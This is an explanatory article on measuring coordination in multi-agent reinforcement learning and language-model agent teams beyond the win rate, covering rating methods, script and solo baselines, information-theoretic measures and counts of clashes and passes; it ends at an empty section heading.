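# Measuring teamwork in game-playing AI teams beyond the win rate

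## What a win rate leaves out and what counts as teamwork

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. Researchers often study it through games, which have fixed rules and a score. Each player that a program controls is called an agent. An agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed. The return of an agent or a team is the total reward it collects in one episode of play. Researchers usually judge a team by its average return or its win rate, which is the share of matches it wins.

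Two football teams can each win 70% of their matches for different reasons. On the first team, the player on the ball passes when an opponent closes in, and one player drops back to cover the goal when the other attacks. On the second, both players run faster and shoot straighter than anyone they meet, and each would play the same way if its partner left the pitch. Their identical win rates don't show this difference, but it can affect their results when opponents or partners change. The second team loses its advantage when it meets a faster opponent. The first may lose its advantage if one of its players is paired with someone who never passes.

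Coordination, or teamwork, means that agents adjust to each other so that the team does better than it would if each agent acted without regard to the others. Individual skill is what an agent contributes regardless of who its teammates are. Coordination requires both adjustment and a better result, and a team can have one without the other. If two defenders each step aside to let the other take the ball, they have adjusted to each other but let in a goal. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar two-part test to pairs of hunting agents. A pair must catch more together than its members do with random partners, and the hunters must also close in on prey jointly, or from opposite sides, more often than randomly moving hunters do.

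### Three games

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams compete for five minutes. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base, carrying it home and running into their own flag. The capture counts only while the team's own flag is at its base, so sending everyone forward is risky. Players can also tag opponents, which sends them back to base after a delay and makes a flag carrier drop the flag. Anyone on the owning team can return a dropped flag by touching it, unless an opponent picks it up first. The agents trained two against two, saw only their own first-person views and could not communicate outside the game.

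The football in this literature is often much simpler than the real game. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) built a two-a-side version in a physics simulator for *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by turning hard. Players pass through one another, so there are no fouls. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Every agent receives the positions and velocities of the ball, its teammate and both opponents.

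In predator-prey games, a team of hunters chases one or more fleeing agents. Atif and colleagues put two predators and two prey on a grid of 5 by 5 or 8 by 8 cells. At each step, every agent moves in one of four directions or stays put, and a predator captures a prey by ending the step in the same cell. The episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. In this version, one predator can capture a prey alone, so the game allows teamwork without requiring it.

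The capture-the-flag and football agents learned through a form of self-play, which means training or testing an agent with and against copies of itself or agents trained alongside it. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 capture-the-flag agents together, and Liu and colleagues trained 32 football agents together. Both groups drew the teammates and opponents for each match from their own population of agents.

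### What else can explain a win

Individual skill is the most obvious alternative to teamwork as an explanation for winning, and the capture-the-flag agents were highly skilled. When Jaderberg and colleagues compared them with experienced human players, the agents' tags hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the humans, and the agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. The researchers then reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents' win rate fell but stayed above the humans', although the average margin in flags became comparable. Aim therefore explains part of the agents' success. The rest could equally come from teamwork, quick reactions or good route-finding, and the experiment cannot separate these.

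Weak opponents can also make a team look good. On the small grid, the trained predators of Atif and colleagues caught randomly moving prey 1.8 to 2.9 times as fast as random predators did. This shows that the predators learned something, but catching randomly moving prey takes little planning. To measure coordination, the researchers used trained prey instead. They compared trained and random predators facing the same prey, so that the prey's skill would not count as the predators' coordination.

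Agents may also react separately to the same event. If two players sprint towards a loose ball, their movements match closely and a spectator may see a joint attack, even though each would have sprinted if the other had not.

Shared habits are harder to classify as teamwork. A convention is an arbitrary habit that works only among agents that share it, such as always going left when two routes look equally good. It can improve results by making a partner's choice predictable, but the agents don't adjust to each other during play, and the gain can vanish when a new partner has a different habit. Self-play hides this problem because partners that learned together tend to share habits. Atif and colleagues point out that a common rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions works as a convention, even when it is only a programming default.

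All four explanations are compatible with a high score. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) reports a predator-prey team that performed well with no coordinated behaviour between its members. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a team that fails to coordinate can score the same as one whose members are individually worse at the task.

### Scores that shift with the opposition

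Even as a measure of a team's strength, whatever its source, a win rate depends on which opponents the team played. The standard ways of turning match results into a ranking also depend on the choice of opponents.

The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives every player a single number. The expected score of player i against player j follows from the difference between their ratings:

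expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400))

Under Elo, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 0.64. After each match, the player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected result. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) identified two faults in Elo. The first is that one number per player can only rank players in a single order. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for each pairing, although paper always beats rock. The same problem arose with three Go programs that beat each other in a circle, where Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The second is that a player's rating can rise without the player improving if more copies of an opponent it beats join the tournament.

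Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging instead. The method uses the table of past results to find a mixture of players (a probability of choosing each one) that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, it takes the most evenly spread one. It then scores each player by its results against that mixture. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three deserve the same score. If an exact copy of C is added, a plain average over opponents, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), gives B a score of +1.15 and A a score of −1.15, only because B has gained an easy opponent and A a hard one. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mixture between C and its copy, so every score stays at zero.

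Liu and colleagues found such a circle in their football game when they ran a million matches among ten teams from earlier training runs. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against team B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ranked B first with 1,084 points, C second with 1,069 and A only fifth with 1,016. Nash averaging, which finds the mixture of teams that no mixture of opponents can exploit, gave weight to only three of the ten teams, including A. By the Elo formula, B's lead over A gives it an expected score of about 60% (Liu and colleagues give 62%), but B won outright in only 40.3% of their matches. Draws blur the comparison, because the percentages count them with wins and Elo counts each as half a win, but a coach who relied on the ratings would have badly underestimated A.

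The choice of opponents mattered again when Liu and colleagues tested newly trained teams. The team with the highest Elo rating in a tournament among themselves had more mixed results against A, B and C.

Balduzzi and colleagues note that Nash averaging's rankings are only as good as the pool of players, and that a slight change in the results can abruptly shift the resulting mixture of players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) agrees that copied agents do not distort the scores, but reports some counter-intuitive effects. Nash averaging can correct a ranking of teams, but it does not measure teamwork, because it takes each team's result as a single number. Similarly, Liu and colleagues rate a team by averaging its members' Elo ratings, which does not account for how well two players suit each other.

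### What published studies report

Despite these weaknesses, researchers have relied heavily on outcome scores. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative agents from 2016 to 2022 and recorded their evaluation methods. Win rate appeared in 50% of the papers, return in 31.3% and reward in 14.6%. Of the 29 game environments in the sample, 19 had only one type of metric. Of the 75 papers, 26 gave no measure of how much results varied, and only one used a statistical test.

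The same survey shows how easily the choice of test maps can change a comparison of outcomes. Its most common environment was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a collection of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. A learning algorithm named QMIX beat an older one, VDN, on all 14 battle maps from the original experiments. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only six of the maps, a number typical of published papers, the difference in performance disappeared.

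*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found much the same habits. A fifth of the new papers did not report how they combined results across runs, and the work still centred on the StarCraft battles and one other set of environments. These counts stop at 2022, and newer papers might do better, but *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) still describes return, success rate and completion time as the usual measures.

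Cardei and colleagues' own experiment gives an idea of how much those measures miss. In it, agents choose among tasks scattered over a map. If several choose the same task, the nearest agent keeps it and the others lose that turn. The researchers made 276 pairwise comparisons of learning algorithms, and in 121 of them the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one algorithm's agents lost turns at least twice as often as the other's. Lost turns are one of the measures the researchers grouped under four broad dimensions of coordination.

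In a further test, Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with a penalty for agents that lost such clashes. Clashes fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8%, while the return from the tasks changed by less than 0.4% in every case. Return evidently did not reflect a real change in behaviour, but the result also suggests that avoiding clashes was worth very little in this game. By the definition above, agents that behave better but gain nothing from it meet only half the standard for teamwork.

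### Measuring a change in behaviour

Looking past the score means comparing behaviours, and since a policy is a set of probabilities, researchers need a way to say how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Kullback-Leibler divergence does this. For every action, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in the first set and its probability in the second, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the first probability:

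D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Suppose an agent passes with probability 0.7 and dribbles with probability 0.3 when its teammate stands on the left. With the teammate on the right, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.877 − 0.294, or about 0.58 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms, the same divergence is 0.84 bits.) If the teammate's position made no difference, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two sets of probabilities gives 0.53 nats, so a study has to state which policy it took as the reference.

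Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity, such as an agent's move, reduces uncertainty about another, such as its teammate's move. Suppose two agents each go left half the time and right half the time. The mutual information is zero if their choices are independent, and one bit if they always go the same way, because seeing one agent's move then reveals the other's. If both go left 40% of the time, both go right 40% of the time and they go different ways in the remaining 20%, it is about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed joint probabilities and those the agents would produce if they chose independently.

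A high value does not mean that one agent responds to the other. If the ball is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, and both agents always run to it, their moves share one bit of information over many matches even if neither agent looks at the other. The usual remedy is to compare moves within the same situation. Counting only the moments when the ball is on the left, for example, reduces the value to zero. This works only if the researcher's description of the situation includes everything that both agents react to. Atif and colleagues compared their predators' moves within the same situation and also subtracted the value they got from shuffled data. They still concluded that the measure rises whenever both predators react to the same situation, and they stopped treating it as a sign that the predators coordinated through their moves.

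## Checking whether the game needs teamwork at all

If one agent can win a game alone, or if a fixed list of moves can win regardless of the state of play, a high score is not evidence of teamwork. Researchers therefore check for both before they evaluate teamwork. They also check whether memory helps and whether a teammate holds information that the others need.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) compared two kitchens in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook onion soup and serve it against the clock. In the first kitchen, the players must cooperate to finish a soup. In the second, either player can do everything alone, though passing onions across a counter is quicker. They counted useful hand-overs, in which one player's action made the other's possible and the ingredient ended up where the team needed it. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional,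 two kinds of agent, each paired with a copy of itself, both earned a reward of 120, but one pair averaged 10.23 useful hand-overs and the other 1.82.

When the agents played with people, the correlation between reward and useful hand-overs was 0.81 in the kitchen that forces cooperation and 0.19 in the one where cooperation is optional. The first figure is high partly because no soup can leave that kitchen without a hand-over. Even so, a researcher can learn something about cooperation from the reward there, but almost nothing in the optional kitchen.

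### Can one agent do the whole job?

*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a problem as k-agent solvable if some group of k of the available agents can reach the goal without the rest. A problem requires cooperation if the full team can solve it but no single agent can. Where one agent is enough, extra agents only save time. The optional kitchen does not require cooperation, and neither does the predator-prey game of Atif and colleagues, in which one hunter can make every capture.

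Proving that no agent can succeed alone requires ruling out every possible plan for each one. Zhang and Kambhampati showed that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast way to solve it. They also looked for conditions that are quicker to check, at least one of which must hold if a problem requires cooperation. One is that the agents differ in what they can do. Delivering a parcel to a street address in another city takes both a truck and a plane, because the truck cannot fly and the plane cannot leave the airport. If the agents are identical, either an agent must be unable to get everywhere it needs to go, or the facts that a plan has to change must depend on each other in a circle. In the first case, for example, delivering two parcels to the ends of two one-way roads takes two trucks, because a truck that delivers the first parcel cannot come back for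 the second.

In a complex game, researchers usually train a solo agent instead. If the agent succeeds, the game does not require cooperation, but if it fails, the cause may be either a need for cooperation or poor training.

A team's large advantage over a single player also doesn't show that the game needs teamwork. If one cook serves three soups in a shift and two cooks serve six, the two could have worked side by side without noticing each other.

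A game can also need two agents without needing them to adjust to each other. The two trucks, for example, only have to avoid choosing the same road. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that some Overcooked tasks may need both agents to contribute to the same plate, but that the agents can complete them while acting fairly independently. The paper suggests this as one reason VDN, which does little to enforce coordination, did relatively well there.

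### Language-model teams against a single agent

The one-agent test is easy to run with language models because the model that plays every member of a team can also work alone. The comparison has to hold computation equal, since a team of five usually generates more text than one agent, and a single agent might do just as well if it could generate as much. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and five team designs the same budget of reasoning tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces as it thinks). On questions that take several steps of reasoning, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless it became poor enough at using the text it was given. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent carrying out the whole workflow in one long conversation could match teams whose members all run on the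 same model.

Teams do beat single agents on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs across 260 configurations with matched computation. Team results ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent, on financial analysis that splits into separate parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning in a crafting game where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once the single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

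Many common tests for language-model agents give them little to coordinate. For *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three popular benchmarks. In two of them, 98% of the tasks were a single piece of work or mostly a sequence of steps. In the third, the figure was 74%, and only 22% of the tasks clearly had substantial branches that depended on each other. The researchers built 48 new tasks in office work and software engineering, each with three to ten substantial branches. In one, an agent or team assigns flats to 48 households, and changing one household's flat can alter its fee, where it collects its keys and which officer meets it.

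Chen and colleagues then compared four teams with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. On each task, every system had the same cap of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens. Three of the four teams achieved a smaller share of the tasks' goals than the single agent with both language models tested. The fourth, Meta-Team, achieved a larger share with both. With DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team averaged 23.88% of the goals, 2.00 points more than the single agent's 21.88%. It did better on 15 tasks, equally well on 20 and worse on 13. The researchers repeatedly redrew the 48 tasks at random and calculated a 95% interval for the gain of −6.14 to 10.05 points, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a moderate loss.

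Most runs with DeepSeek-Flash stopped at the token cap, and no system completed more than three of the 48 tasks. The comparison therefore covers teams working on very hard tasks with tight budgets, and larger budgets might change the ranking. MAC-Bench also lets one agent do all the branches of a task, so its tasks do not require cooperation by Zhang and Kambhampati's definition, even though they contain interdependent work.

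### Can a fixed script win?

An open-loop policy receives only the time step and the agent's identity, so each agent follows a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose two football agents always start in the same places, against opponents who always make the same moves. One agent can run forward for 20 steps and pass to the left, while the other runs down the left for 25 steps and shoots. The pass arrives every time, even though neither agent observes the other.

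If the starting position and the game's responses never vary, some script, meaning a fixed sequence of actions for each agent, is as good as any policy. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge varied nearly this little. They trained two versions of each agent. One received its normal observations and the time step, while the other received only the time step and its identity number, so it could learn only a script. They used two learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, and tried QMIX scripts only on the maps that the MAPPO scripts had not fully solved.

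On four maps (bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z), the MAPPO scripts won as often as the agents with normal sight. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they fell well behind but still won often. MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where QMIX scripts did well. Neither algorithm found a good script on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m. The scripts did get extra information from the game's list of each agent's currently legal actions, which includes an attack only when the enemy is in range.

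A second experiment supported the same conclusion. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team can still expect. Ellis and colleagues trained another network to predict these estimates without any information about the units on either side. For most of an episode, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate, so the details of the battle had little effect on QMIX's estimates.

The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes each team's unit types and starting positions. In some battles the two sides mirror each other across the map, and in others the enemies surround the team. Units also have their true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range, whereas the original gave every type the same ones. The open-loop method could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps, even those where agents with normal sight won often. This shows that agents now have to watch the battle,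 but not that they have to watch each other, since a single soldier in a random battle would also have to look around.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) tested blind agents that received no observations, not even the time step, and learned from reward alone. They played a small game designed to require attention to others. At each step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose, and the team earns reward for correct predictions. Agents that do receive observations see only the previous actions of their two neighbours.

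Sighted agents with memory scored 9.97 points, and blind agents without memory scored 9.23. The blind agents had settled on fixed patterns that their partners could predict. The sighted agents had learned much the same habit, judging by the low mutual information between what they saw and what they did. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a different fixed pattern, scores for every type of agent fell to between 4 and 5 points.

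Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point in each episode, so a prearranged routine no longer worked. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle, sighted agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks could evidently use their observations, but the original game had not required them to. Blind agents also earned substantial returns in some tasks from MaBrax, where a separate agent controls each part of a simulated robot's body.

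### Does memory help?

If agents cannot see everything, the best move may depend on something they saw earlier, such as where a teammate was heading before it went behind a wall. One way to test this is to compare a recurrent policy, which carries information from step to step, with a reactive policy, which uses only the current observation. If the reactive policy scores just as well, agents trained in that game have not needed to remember anything, including anything about their teammates.

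Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, ran this comparison on 37 scenarios from seven sets of games. They trained recurrent and reactive policies in pairs that shared the same algorithm, game and random seed, with ten seeds for each. For every pair they calculated the gap in average return:

memory gap = J(recurrent) − J(reactive)

They then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than expected by chance. For example, if the recurrent policy wins all ten pairs, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,024.

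A better score might come from easier training and have nothing to do with remembering, so the researchers also measured whether agents used their history. Let O be the current observation, A the action and H the history. I is mutual information and E is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The measure, called history–action relevance (HAR), is:

HAR = I(H; A | O) / E(A | O)

Knowing an agent's current observation leaves some uncertainty about its action, and HAR is the share of that uncertainty that the agent's history removes. Suppose an agent reaches a fork that always looks the same. In half of the matches it has earlier seen an enemy on the left, and in the other half on the right. An observer who knows only the current view cannot predict better than chance which way the agent will turn, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the agent turns away from the remembered enemy 90% of the time, knowing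 the history cuts the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so HAR is 0.53.

Estimates of mutual information tend to be above zero even when the variables are unrelated. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recalculated the measure and counted only values above the shuffled average. They concluded that agents benefited from memory when the gap was statistically significant and HAR passed this check.

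HAR passed in all 37 scenarios, but memory reliably improved the return in only 16 (43%). In the other 21, the policies retained some information about the past, but it brought no measurable gain.

| Games | Scenarios where memory improved the return | Scenarios where a teammate's records helped predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving dots that cover landmarks or guide each other) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
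| SMAX, original maps (a faster remake of the StarCraft battles) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game in which players see only each other's cards) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory can help agents even without teamwork, since an agent may use it only to track enemies or count steps. An agent that counts steps can follow a script, which might help explain why memory improved returns on all nine original SMAX maps even though scripts had won on many of the StarCraft maps that the SMAX maps are based on.

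Finding no benefit from memory can also mislead. Memory ought to matter in Hanabi, because players have to work out their own cards from partners' clues. Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the algorithms, which failed to make good use of memory. Another possible reason, given in their 2025 paper, is that the agents in its Hanabi tests could see the entire discard pile, so they didn't have to remember it.

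### Does a teammate hold information that the others need?

The audit's second column comes from a measure called private information flow (PIF). It asks whether agent i's records help predict agent j's action after taking into account what j has seen and done:

PIF from i to j = I(H_i, O_i; A_j | H_j, O_j) / E(A_j | H_j, O_j)

Suppose j's own records leave 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two doors it will open, and adding i's records reduces this to 0.6 bits. PIF is then 0.4. Tessera and colleagues found values above the shuffled average in 26 of the 37 scenarios, or 70%. Results from the two versions of Overcooked support the measure. Players in V1 see the whole kitchen, and PIF passed in one of five layouts. The designers of V2 hid information from teammates, and PIF passed in nine of eleven.

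However, when agents act separately, the exact value of PIF is zero no matter how much they depend on each other's knowledge. Each agent chooses its action from its own history and observation, plus a random draw of its own. Once these are known, a teammate's records cannot improve the prediction of that action. A positive value has to come from an incomplete summary of j's history or from estimation error. The teammate's records then fill in for details of j's situation that the calculation missed.

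Tessera and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased, and they use the shuffled data to correct for this. But shuffling j's actions also breaks their link with j's own observations, so the shuffled data may not reproduce this particular error. The threshold is also low, because about half of all shuffled results would lie above the shuffled average. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that agents needed what their teammates knew.

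A more direct test is to change what each agent can see. Ellis and colleagues did this in an extension of SMACv2 with six agents against five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For each of the other agents, a single random draw decides whether it will ever be able to see that enemy, with probability p that it can. They also removed the list of legal actions, because it would have revealed hidden enemies. When p was 1, so that everyone could see every enemy in range, teams came close to solving some of the battles. When p was 0, they struggled to win even a modest share. The missing information was clearly valuable, and agents could recover some of it only by watching the teammate who had it, for instance by noticing where that teammate was shooting.

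### What trained agents cannot prove

MPE was the only set in which every scenario met all four of the audit's criteria, which also include two measures of dependence between agents' actions. The other games may still sometimes require teamwork. Tessera and colleagues state that their measures describe what policies learned under two common algorithms, and that stronger or weaker algorithms could produce different results for the same game.

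The tests are most conclusive when a simple strategy succeeds. If a script or a solo agent reaches a given score, that score does not require teamwork, though a higher one might. If the simple strategy fails, that is weaker evidence that the game needs teamwork, because a better-trained one might succeed. A tie between recurrent and reactive policies does not prove that memory is unnecessary, since both may have missed a better way to play that depends on it.

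A designer can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing rules that require teamwork. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) does this in ALEM, a survival game of exploring, crafting, trading and fighting. Some of its tasks give no reward unless several agents act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and a teammate must finish it within a short time. A third kind gives a small reward to an agent working alone and a larger one for joint action, so only part of the game strictly requires cooperation.

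ALEM also scores coordination tasks separately from ordinary ones. On the hardest setting, a team of GPT-5.4 agents earned 11.8% of the available reward on ordinary tasks and 4.2% on coordination tasks. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 13.8% and 17.5%. The two teams were close on ordinary tasks, but the Gemini team earned about four times as much of the coordination reward.

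## Counting coordinated behaviour in ordinary matches

The most direct evidence of teamwork is how often agents pass, block each other or leave a job to a teammate in ordinary matches. Researchers can count these events from recorded matches without staging anything. It is harder to choose which events to count and what to compare the counts with.

### Choosing what to count

Cardei and colleagues propose three steps. The first is to find the moments when the agents' choices depend on each other, such as when two free agents choose from the same list of jobs. The second is to count something that visibly goes right or wrong at those moments and, where possible, divide by the number of moments. The third is to read the result together with the score.

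Dividing clashes by the number of decisions matters because a longer or busier match gives agents more chances to clash. In the researchers' task-choosing game, total clashes rose when they added tasks, but clashes per decision could still fall. On the largest map, agents trained separately with a method called IQL had 0.164 clashes per decision with 25 tasks and 0.101 with 100.

Cardei and colleagues sort their statistics into four dimensions. Interference covers agents duplicating or obstructing each other's work. Joint completion is the progress the team makes on shared tasks, and participation is how the work is spread among its members. Efficiency covers the wasted moves, waiting and delay involved in making that progress. A statistic can belong to more than one dimension, and the researchers advise against merging them all into one coordination score.

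The researchers applied these dimensions to three games. The first was the task-choosing game. In the second, Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their combined level is at least as high as the item's. In the third, Robotic Warehouse, agents carry shelves along shared aisles and see only part of the floor.

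| Dimension | Choosing tasks | Collecting food | Moving shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Tasks that several agents choose at once | Failed attempts to lift food | Forward moves that fail |
| Joint completion | Tasks finished per step | Food collected per step | Deliveries per step |
| Participation | Different tasks that agents take on | How evenly agents share the lifting, and with how many partners | How evenly agents share the deliveries |
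| Efficiency | Agents left idle by clashes | Delay between enough agents arriving and the food being lifted | Steps per delivery, and the share of turns spent doing nothing |

### Clashes, lost turns and tasks kept

In the task-choosing game, an agent that has secured a task walks to it and completes it before choosing again. Agents' choices can therefore clash only at steps when some of them are free. For each such step, Cardei and colleagues define three statistics:

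- assignment conflicts = the number of tasks that more than one agent chooses
- forced idling = the number of agents that lose a conflict and miss the turn
- assignment diversity = the number of different tasks that agents keep after the conflicts are settled

Suppose five free agents choose tasks 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Tasks 1 and 2 each attract two agents, so there are two conflicts. In each conflict, the nearer agent keeps the task and the other idles, so two agents idle and the team keeps three tasks. If the agents had chosen 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, there would have been only one conflict, but three agents would have idled and the team would have kept two tasks. Counting conflicts therefore shows how often choices collide, but forced idling is the measure of how many turns the team loses as a result.

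Assignment diversity is a weaker measure of how well agents spread out than its name suggests. Every free agent either keeps a task or idles, so diversity at any step is the number of free agents minus the number forced to idle. A team that finishes all its tasks in an episode keeps each one exactly once, however badly its members spread out, so its average diversity per time step mostly reflects speed. The published figures fit this. With five agents and 12 tasks, a method called FDQN finished 0.541 tasks per step, or 0.108 per agent, and its reported diversity per agent was 0.109.

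### Different behaviour behind the same return

Among the 121 pairs of methods with nearly equal returns, Cardei and colleagues also found 31 in which conflicts differed by at least a factor of two. Conflicts, forced idling or both differed by a factor of three or more in 26 pairs, and by a factor of five or more in nine. The pairs overlap because each method appears in many of them, and two of the methods, MAPPO and IPPO, had identical average returns in seven of the nine versions of the game. The counts therefore describe these methods well but are not 121 separate tests.

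One of the widest gaps in lost turns appeared in the version with five agents and 100 tasks. IQL and MAA2C, a method whose agents share information during training, had similar average returns of 6,106 and 6,090, but IQL's agents lost 0.154 turns per decision step, about nine times MAA2C's 0.017.

This made so little difference because of the game's rules. The team keeps at least one task at every decision step, so 100 tasks take at most 100 such steps, and IQL's agents lost at most about 15 turns to clashes. At IQL's pace of 0.203 tasks per step, finishing all 100 tasks takes about 493 steps, or nearly 2,500 turns for five agents. Clashes therefore wasted no more than about 0.6% of the team's turns.

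The methods might have differed only because nothing in the reward discouraged clashes. The researchers tested this with their penalty for clashes, which they subtracted from the reward of FDQN, QMIX and IQL:

training reward = task reward − number of agents that lose a clash

The penalty reduced clashes, but the methods still differed. FDQN's clash rate was 0.076, the third method's was 0.124, and IQL's was 0.233, about three times FDQN's. FDQN chooses actions for the whole team centrally, while IQL's agents learn and act separately. This may explain some of the remaining gap, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

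### When few collisions mean little work

In Level-Based Foraging, two-agent teams that could see the whole grid had returns of 0.984 when trained with MAPPO and 0.994 when trained with IQL. Both teams collected nearly all the food within the time limit. However, 53.2% of the MAPPO team's attempts to lift food failed, compared with 18.8% of the IQL team's, and the IQL team collected food 16% faster.

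Cardei and colleagues count synchronization failures separately to see why attempts fail. Suppose an item has level 3 and two agents have level 2 each. If one agent tries to lift the item while the other is elsewhere, the attempt fails because one agent's level is too low. If both stand beside the item but only one lifts, that is a synchronization failure. Synchronization failures made up only 3.4% of the MAPPO team's attempts and 0.4% of the IQL team's. Most of the MAPPO team's failures therefore happened before enough agents had reached the item. In some of these, an agent may have kept trying while its partner was on the way.

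A team with a lower rate of failed lifts can still collect fewer items. Among three-agent teams that could see the whole grid, QMIX had the lowest failure rate, at 20.6%, but collected an average of only 0.16 items per episode. IPPO collected 2.97 with a failure rate of 57.1%.

The warehouse gave a similar result. In a layout with four agents, 0.16% of the MAPPO team's forward moves failed, compared with 2.27% of the IPPO team's, but the MAPPO team also made fewer deliveries, averaging 0.12 per episode against 2.71. Its lower failure rate therefore doesn't show that it was better at keeping out of the way. The delivery averages come from five training runs with widely varying results, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

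Average steps per delivery can make an inactive team look efficient, because the software recorded zero for any episode without a delivery. If a team makes one delivery in a 500-step episode and none in the next nine, this rule gives an average of 50 steps per delivery, although the team actually took 5,000 steps to make one. The MAPPO team averaged 42.3 steps per delivery and the IPPO team 131.9, but these averages alone do not show that MAPPO was three times as fast. Cardei and colleagues therefore read this statistic only alongside the number of deliveries.

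### Passes in the 2019 football game

In the two-a-side football game from 2019, Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two agents on the same team kicked the ball in succession, and an interception whenever the second agent was an opponent. Both totals stayed flat throughout training, which suggests that the agents' passing did not improve.

The frequency of passes longer than 10 metres rose sharply, eventually matching that of interceptions over the same distance, which stayed flat. Such a pass covers more than 40% of the length of the 24-metre test pitch. Distance matters because two players crowding around the ball can produce short passes just by touching it in turn. The agents did crowd the ball early on, when the share of time teammates spent at least 5 metres apart fell, but that share later rose.

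After one player kicks the ball, any of three others can touch it next, and only one of them is a teammate. If all three were equally likely to reach it, there would be two interceptions for every pass. Equal numbers of long passes and interceptions would therefore mean twice as many passes per interception as chance would produce. This comparison is rough, because players do not reach the ball at random. A teammate who happens to stand upfield, for example, will receive some long kicks that nobody aimed.

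A change in the training rewards could also explain the change in spacing. Agents earned a small extra reward for running towards the ball, and the training process adjusted the weight of this reward according to match results. Its relative weight fell quickly, which would lead agents to chase the ball less whether or not they responded to their teammates' positions. Since the adjustments favoured agents that won, chasing less probably did help, but the spacing figures alone cannot show that the players were adjusting to each other.

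### Positions and chances in humanoid football

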